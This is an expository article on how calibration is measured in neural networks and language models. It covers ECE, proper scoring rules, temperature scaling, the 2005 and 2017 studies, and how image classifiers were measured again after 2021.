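# Loss of calibration in modern deep networks and after RLHF fine-tuning

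## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, a weather service's 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on seven out of ten of the days they cover. The same standard applies to a neural network that labels photographs or a language model that answers exam questions. Good calibration helps people decide which answers to check before acting on them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks correctness, that model is much more useful because its low confidence marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

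*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that deep image classifiers were more accurate than the networks of a decade earlier but also overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that large language models they had trained on human preferences had lost calibration. How serious such a loss is depends a good deal on what one measures.

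### Confidence, accuracy and the reliability diagram

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed set. It gives a probability to every label, and its answer is the label with the highest one. That highest probability is its confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

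Out of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, in other words, about 80 should be right.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a more extreme example, in which a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half cats and half dogs is calibrated but not very useful. An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. One that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 99.9% is overconfident.

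A model can also rank its answers well by confidence and still be poorly calibrated. It may give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, which helps in deciding which to check, while all its confidence scores are too high.

Meteorologists were comparing forecasts with outcomes long before calibration became a concern for neural networks. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and listed how often it rained in each group. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the probability scale.

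A reliability diagram is that table drawn as a graph. The researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, then plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence in that bin. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. With accuracy on the vertical axis, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) mistakenly reverses the two. The diagram does not show how many answers fall in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

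Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size.

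Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 48/60, or 0.8, which leaves a gap of 0.1. Accuracy in the second is 24/40, or 0.6, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Because the formula takes absolute values, an ECE of 0.06 could mean too much confidence or too little. Here the model is overconfident, because its mean confidence is 78% and its overall accuracy is 72%.

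### Log loss, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

ECE looks at groups of answers. Other measures score each prediction by itself and take the average. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

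$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. (Brier's original version added up the squared differences over all the possible outcomes, so for rain or no rain it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. Older numbers need halving before anyone compares them.)

Both scores belong to a family called proper scoring rules. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one that comes from reporting the probability she actually believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For log loss the proof takes a line. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected loss is

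$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and its slope, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$. Exaggeration costs something on average, and so does excessive caution.

Accuracy does not give forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes that rain is 60% likely gets the same expected accuracy whether she reports 60% or 99%, since "rain" is her top answer either way. Some other rules that look sensible reward overconfidence. For example, a linear rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the forecaster's belief is 60%, a report of $p$ has an expected score of 0.6$p$ + 0.4(1 − $p$), or 0.4 + 0.2$p$, which is highest when she claims to be certain ($p$ = 1). Gneiting and Raftery show the same failure for forecasts of continuous quantities.

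The table below shows how these measures differ on the 100 questions. Its Brier scores and log losses treat each answer as either right or wrong. All three models give the same answers, so all have an accuracy of 72%.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| 0.8 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 |
| 0.72 on all 100 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 |

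Lowering 0.9 to 0.8 improves every measure. The Brier score falls by 0.006, which is exactly the squared gap (0.01) times the share of answers affected (60%). This is because the average of any proper loss splits into a calibration error and a remainder that no adjustment of the confidence numbers can remove (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *V-ECE*). The bottom row is a model whose confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score of the three. Its log loss is slightly better than the overconfident model's because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The 12 wrong answers at confidence 0.9 account for nearly half of the top row's total.

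### Why training on log loss should give calibration

Developers normally train classifiers to minimize log loss. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, minimizing log loss also produces calibration, because the expected loss is lowest when the model gives each input its true probabilities. Among all the inputs where such a model gives a label a probability of 0.8, that label is correct 80% of the time.

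Calibration depends on the model's flexibility as well as the amount of data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which a model remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Members of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line and members of the other between −1 and 3, so the true probability of each class is one half throughout the overlap from −1 to 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which has to slope through that overlap, so it is badly miscalibrated even at the lowest log loss it can reach. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be calibrated but have a higher loss.

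Błasiok and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected loss. For example, if changing every 0.9 to 0.8 would lower the loss, the model is miscalibrated. They suggest that well-trained networks tend to be calibrated because a large network can often build such an adjustment into its own final layers. But the condition concerns loss on new data. A network can drive its loss on a small training set close to zero while its loss on new examples rises, and then the argument gives no reason to expect calibration.

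### Temperature scaling

The condition also points to a repair: take the finished model, leave its insides alone and relabel its confidence. Temperature scaling does this with a single number. Before a classifier produces probabilities it produces a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each label $k$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$ first:

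$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher $T$ flattens them towards an even spread, and a lower $T$ sharpens them towards certainty. The researcher chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues, who introduced the method for calibration, found it surprisingly effective.

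Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. It divides every label's score by the same positive number, so the label with the highest score stays the same. Accuracy therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model needs temperature scaling or has already had it.

A single temperature may not correct every confidence level. Suppose the 100 questions above had two options each. A temperature of about 1.58 lowers the 0.9 answers to 0.8, but it also lowers the 0.6 answers to 0.56, which makes them slightly underconfident. ECE therefore falls from 0.06 to about 0.015.

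The temperature setting in language models, which makes the output more or less random, uses the same arithmetic as temperature scaling. But the software then draws words at random from the adjusted probabilities, so the setting can change what the model writes.

### The weaknesses of ECE

ECE is the usual metric in this field, but it has serious faults. The bottom row of the table showed one of them. Any model that ignores its input and always gives the average accuracy as its confidence gets an ECE of zero, or close to zero on a finite test set. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, also points this out. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a low value means little unless accuracy and a proper score are reported with it.

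The measured calibration error also depends on the width of the bins. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. Both halves are off by 10 points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its measured error is zero. Narrower bins that separated the two halves would reveal the errors. Kumar and colleagues found this effect in a classifier they had already recalibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the usual 15 bins, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02, but with finer bins they found it was at least twice that. They used a version of the measure that squares the gaps, but they report the same pattern for ordinary ECE.

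Using more bins does not solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers and its measured accuracy depends more on chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at confidence 0.8, on average 20 will be right, but the number varies by chance, and the typical gap between accuracy and confidence is about 6 percentage points. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 examples and 15 bins each time, and the measured error was systematically large. The bias can go in either direction, depending on the number of bins and examples. In another of their simulations, detecting a true miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than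 500 the error had to exceed 10% for the test to detect it reliably. Many language model benchmarks have only a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) also criticizes ECE for considering only the top answer, when a doctor may care a great deal about the probability of the second or third most likely disease. The paper also found that the ranking of repair methods changed drastically with the choice of measure. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method had an error of 0.007 by ECE and 0.021 by a variant that computes the gaps separately for each class.

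Statisticians have proposed many replacements for ECE. Berta and colleagues' estimator uses no bins and measures how much the best relabelling it can find would improve a score on held-out data. Most published results still use ECE, though, and are best read for large differences measured in the same way. The choice of bins is unlikely to explain a jump from 1% to 10% on thousands of questions, but a one-point difference between two papers that used different bins and different tests may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

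### How developers make a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text to lower its log loss on the token that actually comes next, which produces a base model. Because log loss is a proper score and much of the data appears only once in training, this stage comes fairly close to the ideal conditions for calibration. Strictly, it should produce calibration about *text*. If half the documents that answer some question get it wrong, a good base model will give the wrong answer half the probability. For exam questions with a published key, calibration about text is nearly the same as calibration about which answer is correct.

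Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on example instructions and good responses to them. The model is normally still scored by log loss, but on a much smaller and more uniform dataset, and its probabilities shift to match that data.

Preference training comes next and does not use a proper score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which they will prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty normally limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In theory, the best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where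 $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, a modest difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is designed to reach the same solution but trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Neither method's objective contains a term for whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

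Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution or running a program against tests. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the expected reward on a question is the probability that the model produces the correct answer. This is the linear rule described earlier, which favours claiming certainty. If a model puts 60% of its probability on one answer and 40% on another, and those probabilities match the chance that each is correct, it would get more reward on average by always giving the first answer. How far training pushes a model in that direction depends on the penalty, the data and the length of the run, so the effect has to be measured.

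### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

It is fairly clear where to find an image classifier's confidence, but with a language model there are at least two places to look. One is the output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat the model as an ordinary classifier. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean low confidence in the substance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that even for multiple choice, the result depends on decisions such as which tokens count as the answer.

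Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model may write "I am 80% sure", which is its stated confidence. This is part of the generated text and need not match the model's underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on earlier experiments, observe that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on the other. Models also signal doubt by hedging or by abstention, which means declining to answer, as in "I don't know". People who use a chatbot see only the text, so they have to rely on stated confidence and hedges, while software with access to the probabilities can use those instead.

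## Small networks in 2005 and deep image classifiers in 2017

Guo and colleagues contrasted the networks of 2017 with those of a decade earlier, and part of their evidence for the older ones came from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005). That study compared ten learning methods: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs), naive Bayes, a nearest-neighbour method and five methods built from decision trees.

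### Ten methods on eight yes-or-no problems

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained every method on 4,000 cases per problem. The eight problems were yes-or-no questions about rows of numbers, such as whether a record described the letter O or whether farmland in an aerial survey was growing one kind of soybean. Two came from medicine and one from the Stanford Linear Accelerator. For each model, they drew a reliability diagram that sorted cases into ten bins by the predicted probability of "yes" rather than by confidence in the top answer.

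For neural networks, the points lay close to the diagonal. The experiments also included two standard corrections. Platt scaling passes a model's raw score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. These corrections slightly improved the networks' probabilities on one of the eight problems but made them worse on average across all eight.

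Most of the other methods needed correction more. SVMs and boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0.5. Naive Bayes was overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1, because it treats every attribute as independent evidence and so counts the same information several times when attributes overlap. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities before correction, and boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best after it.

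Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana note that a network with a single sigmoid output already ends in the S-shaped curve that Platt scaling adds to an SVM. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) had reached the same conclusion about networks in an earlier version of the work, which they presented at a meteorologists' conference in January 2005. That version used seven methods, seven problems and 2,000 models per problem.

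The 2005 study trained networks of many sizes and, for the reliability diagrams, showed the best-calibrated one for each problem. For the final comparison of scores, it used the model that did best on 1,000 held-out cases. The study therefore found that a careful researcher could get well-calibrated probabilities from a neural network without correcting them, but not that any network trained to high accuracy would be well calibrated.

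### Complaints of overconfidence before 2017

By 2015 people building deep networks were already complaining of overconfidence, mostly because they thought it reduced accuracy. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper about an ImageNet classifier, traced the problem to the training target, which gives the correct label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. No finite logits reach that target, so training keeps pushing the correct label's score further above the rest, and the network may fit its training examples too closely. The paper's remedy, label smoothing, lowers the target for the correct label to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all the labels. This reduced the share of wrong top answers from 23.1% to 22.8%. The paper reported only error rates, but *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) later showed that the method also brings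 confidence closer to accuracy.

In *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, Chorowski and Jaitly (2016) found the same problem in a speech recogniser. Their network put so much probability on its top choice for each letter that the search for the best transcript seldom explored sensible alternatives. To reduce word errors, they divided the logits by temperatures between 1.3 and 4, without retraining, and the search found better transcripts. Guo and colleagues used the same arithmetic for calibration the following year.

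In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) added a penalty for confident outputs to the log loss and tested it on six benchmarks, from handwritten digits to translation. On CIFAR-10, error fell from 7.04% to 6.77%. They reported error rates, translation quality and perplexity (a transformation of log loss), but did not compare confidence with accuracy.

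Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on its wrong answers, and that a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. They concluded that these probabilities are misleading if taken at face value but good for ranking, because wrong answers tended to get lower confidence than right ones. They also cited similar observations going back to 1998.

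High confidence on wrong answers does not prove miscalibration, however. The CIFAR-10 network was about 95% accurate. If a model with that accuracy gave every answer 95% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence on wrong answers would also be 95%.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, did treat calibration as a goal in its own right. They averaged the probabilities of several separately trained networks and scored the result by log loss and the Brier score. But none of these papers compared current networks with older ones to see whether calibration had worsened.

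### LeNet and ResNet on the same photographs

Guo and colleagues made that comparison with a 5-layer LeNet, a 1998 design, and a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 labels instead of 10. Both sets have 45,000 photographs for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

| Network and dataset | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
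|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.33 | 0.21 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet made far fewer mistakes than the LeNet, but its ECE was more than three times as high. The ResNet was overconfident. According to *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021), a Wide ResNet from the same experiments had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

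The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet's ECE was 4.6% and the LeNet's was 3.02%, so quoting only the CIFAR-100 figures gives the most dramatic comparison. But a low error rate also leaves less room for overconfidence. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, a network that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above its error rate. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's ECE was about three quarters of its error rate and the LeNet's was about a fifth. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 59% and 11%. Relative to its error rate, the ResNet was therefore much more overconfident on both datasets. Guo and colleagues use the same ratio to explain why networks had an ECE below 1% on two datasets where error was only 2% to 3%.

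Log loss ranks the two networks differently from ECE. Even before any correction, the ResNet had a lower log loss than the LeNet on both datasets. The overconfident ResNet was still the better forecaster by this proper score, because its higher accuracy lowered the loss more than its miscalibration raised it.

Guo and colleagues found the same problem in other designs and in networks that classify news articles and film reviews. Across the 19 combinations of network and dataset they measured, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

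Calibration probably depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the network. A 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet had an ECE of 5.48%, a third of the CIFAR-100 ResNet's, although it was deeper and its error rate (22.31%) was not much lower. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs, compared with 45,000 for the CIFAR-100 network. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

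### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues changed one feature at a time to see which modern training practices were associated with overconfidence. They began with the size of ResNets on CIFAR-100. In one series they kept 64 filters (pattern detectors) in each layer and added layers, and in another they kept 14 layers and added filters. Larger networks could make fewer mistakes, but ECE grew substantially with both depth and width. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

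Guo and colleagues next tested batch normalization, which keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range and makes very deep networks easier to train. It made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. This held at high and low learning rates (the size of each training step). They say it is hard to pinpoint how batch normalization affects a model's final predictions.

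Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that developers use to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. With a 110-layer ResNet, accuracy was best at a moderate amount of weight decay, but calibration kept improving well past that point. ECE rose slightly at the strongest settings, possibly because so large a penalty interfered with training. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy will therefore choose too little for good calibration. The best ImageNet models of 2015 also used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones, partly because batch normalization seemed to make it less necessary.

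Even a small network can be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* proves that plain logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow the logistic curve. In the limit the paper studies, the calibration error is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of input attributes and $n$ the number of training examples. The 2005 study found logistic regression to be among the well-calibrated methods, but most of its problems had between 16 and 200 attributes for 4,000 examples. That puts $d/n$ between 0.4% and 5%, and an error of that order would be hard to see on a reliability diagram. A deep network can have far more weights than training examples. The formula does not carry over to that case, but a model's flexibility probably still has to be judged against the amount of data.

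### How log loss overfits while accuracy improves

Training on log loss should give calibrated probabilities when data are unlimited. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, attributes the overconfidence to finite data, in which each example usually appears with only one label. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that 70% of such photographs show cats and 30% show dogs. If the training set contains this photograph once, labelled "cat", a network flexible enough to fit it individually gets the lowest training loss by giving "cat" a probability of 1.

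Once the network classifies every training photograph correctly, its training accuracy cannot rise, but its log loss can still fall. The loss on a correct answer is 0.11 at 90% confidence, 0.01 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. Training therefore keeps adjusting the weights to raise confidence. One simple way to do this for every photograph at once is to make the weights larger, which widens the gaps between the logits.

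If a classifier has two labels and the correct label's logit is 2 higher than the other's on every training example, its confidence is 88% and its training log loss is 0.127. If training doubles all the logits, confidence rises to 98% and the loss falls to 0.018.

Suppose the network is right on 90% of new examples and wrong on 10%, and its chosen label leads by the same 2 in both cases. Before the doubling, its confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 90%, so it is close to calibrated. After the doubling, its confidence is 98% but its accuracy is still 90%. The log loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.13 to 4.02, and the average test log loss rises from 0.327 to 0.418, so the network has overfitted the log loss without losing accuracy.

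Guo and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and both test error and test log loss dropped at once. The log loss then rose during the rest of training, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. Choosing the version with the lowest validation error will therefore give a later and more overconfident network than choosing the one with the lowest validation log loss.

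Larger logits explain the rising log loss but not the falling error, since doubling every logit doesn't change any of the network's answers. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) explain how both can happen in a simpler setting, linear classifiers trained on data that a flat boundary can separate without a mistake. No finite set of weights minimizes the log loss on such data, because lengthening weights that separate the classes always lowers it. Ordinary gradient descent lengthens the weights without limit while slowly turning them towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes.

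The direction of the weights determines which answer the classifier gives, and their length determines how confident it is. After $t$ steps, the training loss has shrunk roughly in proportion to $1/t$, but the direction's distance from its limit has shrunk only in proportion to $1/\log t$. The decision boundary can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has become tiny. Soudry and colleagues say this can help explain why further training helps even while the validation loss rises. Their proof does not cover a whole deep network, so this is only a plausible explanation for the ResNet.

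Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, later looked at which test photographs caused the rise. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked its right and wrong test answers separately. After the learning rate dropped at pass 150, average test log loss and ECE both rose. As in the two-label example, the whole increase in loss came from wrong answers, in which the network grew ever more confident, while the loss on right answers kept falling.

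Developers can stop training before the log loss starts to rise, but this may reduce accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues tried a version of this by keeping the network with the best ECE on validation data. It was better calibrated on the test set, but its test error was significantly higher. If accuracy matters most, it makes more sense to finish training and correct the confidence afterwards.

### What temperature scaling repaired

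Dividing the logits by one number, the temperature, is a natural correction if training has made them too large. In the two-label example, a temperature of 2 would undo the doubling exactly. A single temperature may not fully correct a real network, but on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, lower than the LeNet's 2.02% after scaling. The ResNet's log loss fell from 1.50 to 1.04, so the wrong scale had accounted for about 30% of the original loss. The LeNet's log loss barely changed.

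More elaborate corrections did no better on this network. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, reduced ECE to 2.66% but changed some of the answers, raising the error from 27.83% to 34.78%. Matrix scaling fits a full linear transformation of the logits, which takes more than 10,000 parameters for 100 labels. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 validation images to fit them on, so the method overfitted and ECE rose to 25.49%.

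Vector scaling can rescale each class's logit by a different amount, but the fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class, and the resulting ECE was 1.32%. This suggests that the ResNet's logits were mostly wrong by one common factor. They still contained information about which answers were doubtful, so anyone with some held-out labeled examples could recover usable probabilities in a fraction of a second.

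Temperature scaling worked less well on two sets of news articles. On 20 News, it only roughly halved the ECE, from 8.02% to 4.11%. On Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated, ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. All these tests used validation and test data from the same source. Mukhoti and colleagues note that temperature scaling does not calibrate a model once the kind of data changes. For example, a temperature fitted on images from one hospital scanner may not suit images from another.

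### Comparing 2005 with 2017

The two studies differed in almost every respect, so the loss of calibration they seem to show between 2005 and 2017 may not be due to changes in neural networks alone.

| | Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 2 | 2 to 1,000 |
| Inputs | rows of numbers | mostly photographs, some text |
| Training examples | 4,000 | 45,000 for CIFAR, 1.3 million for ImageNet |
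| Choice of network | best calibration or best held-out performance among many settings | training recipe from each design's own paper |
| Main evidence | reliability diagrams for the probability of "yes", squared error, log loss | ECE for the confidence in the top answer |

The choice of network may be the most important difference between the two studies. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana selected their networks for good probabilities, while Guo and colleagues used state-of-the-art designs and training methods from researchers who were competing on accuracy. Some of the apparent loss of calibration could therefore reflect a change in what researchers were selecting for. Readers also can't calculate the size of the loss from the two papers, because the 2005 study did not report ECE.

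One of Guo and colleagues' tests came close to the conditions of 2005. They trained a network on 6,920 film reviews to classify each as positive or negative. The network, a recurrent one that processes each sentence as a tree of phrases, got 11.81% of its answers wrong and had an ECE of 6.63%. So having only two labels and a few thousand examples does not guarantee calibration. However, this result comes from a single network tested on 1,821 reviews, and the 2005 networks used tabular data rather than text.

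Comparing the LeNet with the ResNet is fairer, because both were tested on the same photographs with the same measure. But the LeNet is an old design that Guo and colleagues trained themselves, not a network trained in the earlier period, and it is the only old design they tested. It also differs from the ResNet in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference affected calibration.

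The single-feature experiments are better evidence of causation. Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", though in their conclusion they describe strong effects on calibration. Their disclaimer seems a little too cautious for the experiments but about right for the change between 2005 and 2017. When they added layers to a ResNet and held its width fixed, ECE went up, and the added layers are the obvious cause. But each experiment used one family of networks, and none of them shows how much of the difference between 2005 and 2017 came from size, batch normalization or weaker weight decay. They also don't show whether more accurate networks must be more overconfident, and some later image classifiers are more accurate without being more overconfident.

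## Image classifiers measured again from 2021 to 2025

Newer designs soon overtook the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues had tested. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) asked whether the newer designs were overconfident too. They compared ECE with classification error for each of 180 models from 16 families. The models in a family share a design and differ mainly in size.

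### More accurate and better calibrated

Two of the families do not use convolution, the method by which a ResNet scans an image with small pattern detectors. The Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, a design that first succeeded in language models. MLP-Mixer uses only simple, fully connected layers. Both families, along with BiT, a family of large ResNets, were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet challenge, and than two ImageNet networks from the 2017 study. The Brier score and log loss gave much the same results, so the finding does not depend on the flaws of ECE.

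Minderer and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to every model. ViT and MLP-Mixer were still better calibrated than older designs, but BiT's calibration was now similar to that of the ResNets of 2017. BiT's advantage over those networks before scaling therefore came mostly from its overall level of confidence.

### What remained of the 2017 trend

Larger models still tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones from the same family, at least on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In one pair of ViTs, the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, while the larger had 11.8% and 1.7%. The one exception among the main families was ResNeXt-WSL, which was trained on social media images and their hashtags. Its larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

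Differences this small depend on how one measures them. Among the BiT models, the relationship between ECE and error changed direction with the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues normally used 100 bins of about 400 photographs each. In bins of that size, chance alone typically produces a gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1.6 percentage points where 80% of answers are right, but about 0.4 points where 99% are right. Extra bins therefore inflate the ECE of less accurate models most. This bias can't explain the difference between the two ViTs, because the larger one was more accurate and had the higher ECE.

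The 0.7 points also matter little next to a 7.6-point difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost to a user who can refer doubtful images to a person at a fixed price. For most realistic prices and referral rates, the more accurate model of a pair cost less to use, even when its ECE was higher.

The calibration ranking of large and small models reversed under distribution shift, when test data differ from training data. Minderer and colleagues tested models on ImageNet photographs that other researchers had damaged in 15 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. Error and ECE generally rose with severity, but more slowly for larger models and for the ViT and MLP-Mixer families. At high severity, the larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. A small model chosen for its low ECE on clean photographs could therefore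 be worse calibrated than a larger one in bad weather or with a dirty lens.

### Pretraining data and architecture

The newer models had also seen far more data. Their developers first pretrained them on a large collection of images and then trained them further on ImageNet. To see whether this accounted for the better calibration, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models with different pretraining sets. These are the ECEs after temperature scaling:

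| Pretraining set | Images | Smaller BiT model (R50x1) | Larger BiT model (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

The largest dataset is about 230 times the size of the smallest (described in the paper as a 300-fold increase). With more data, ECE hardly changed for the smaller model and went up and then down for the larger one, with no clear trend. More data made the models more accurate. Longer pretraining also improved accuracy but made calibration slightly worse.

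Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture, particularly the absence of convolution, explained the differences in calibration between model families, since neither size nor pretraining did. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) gives evidence against this. It compared a ViT with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. Both classified 85.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and ConvNeXt was better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues had mostly compared ViTs with older convolutional networks, which were usually also trained with older methods.

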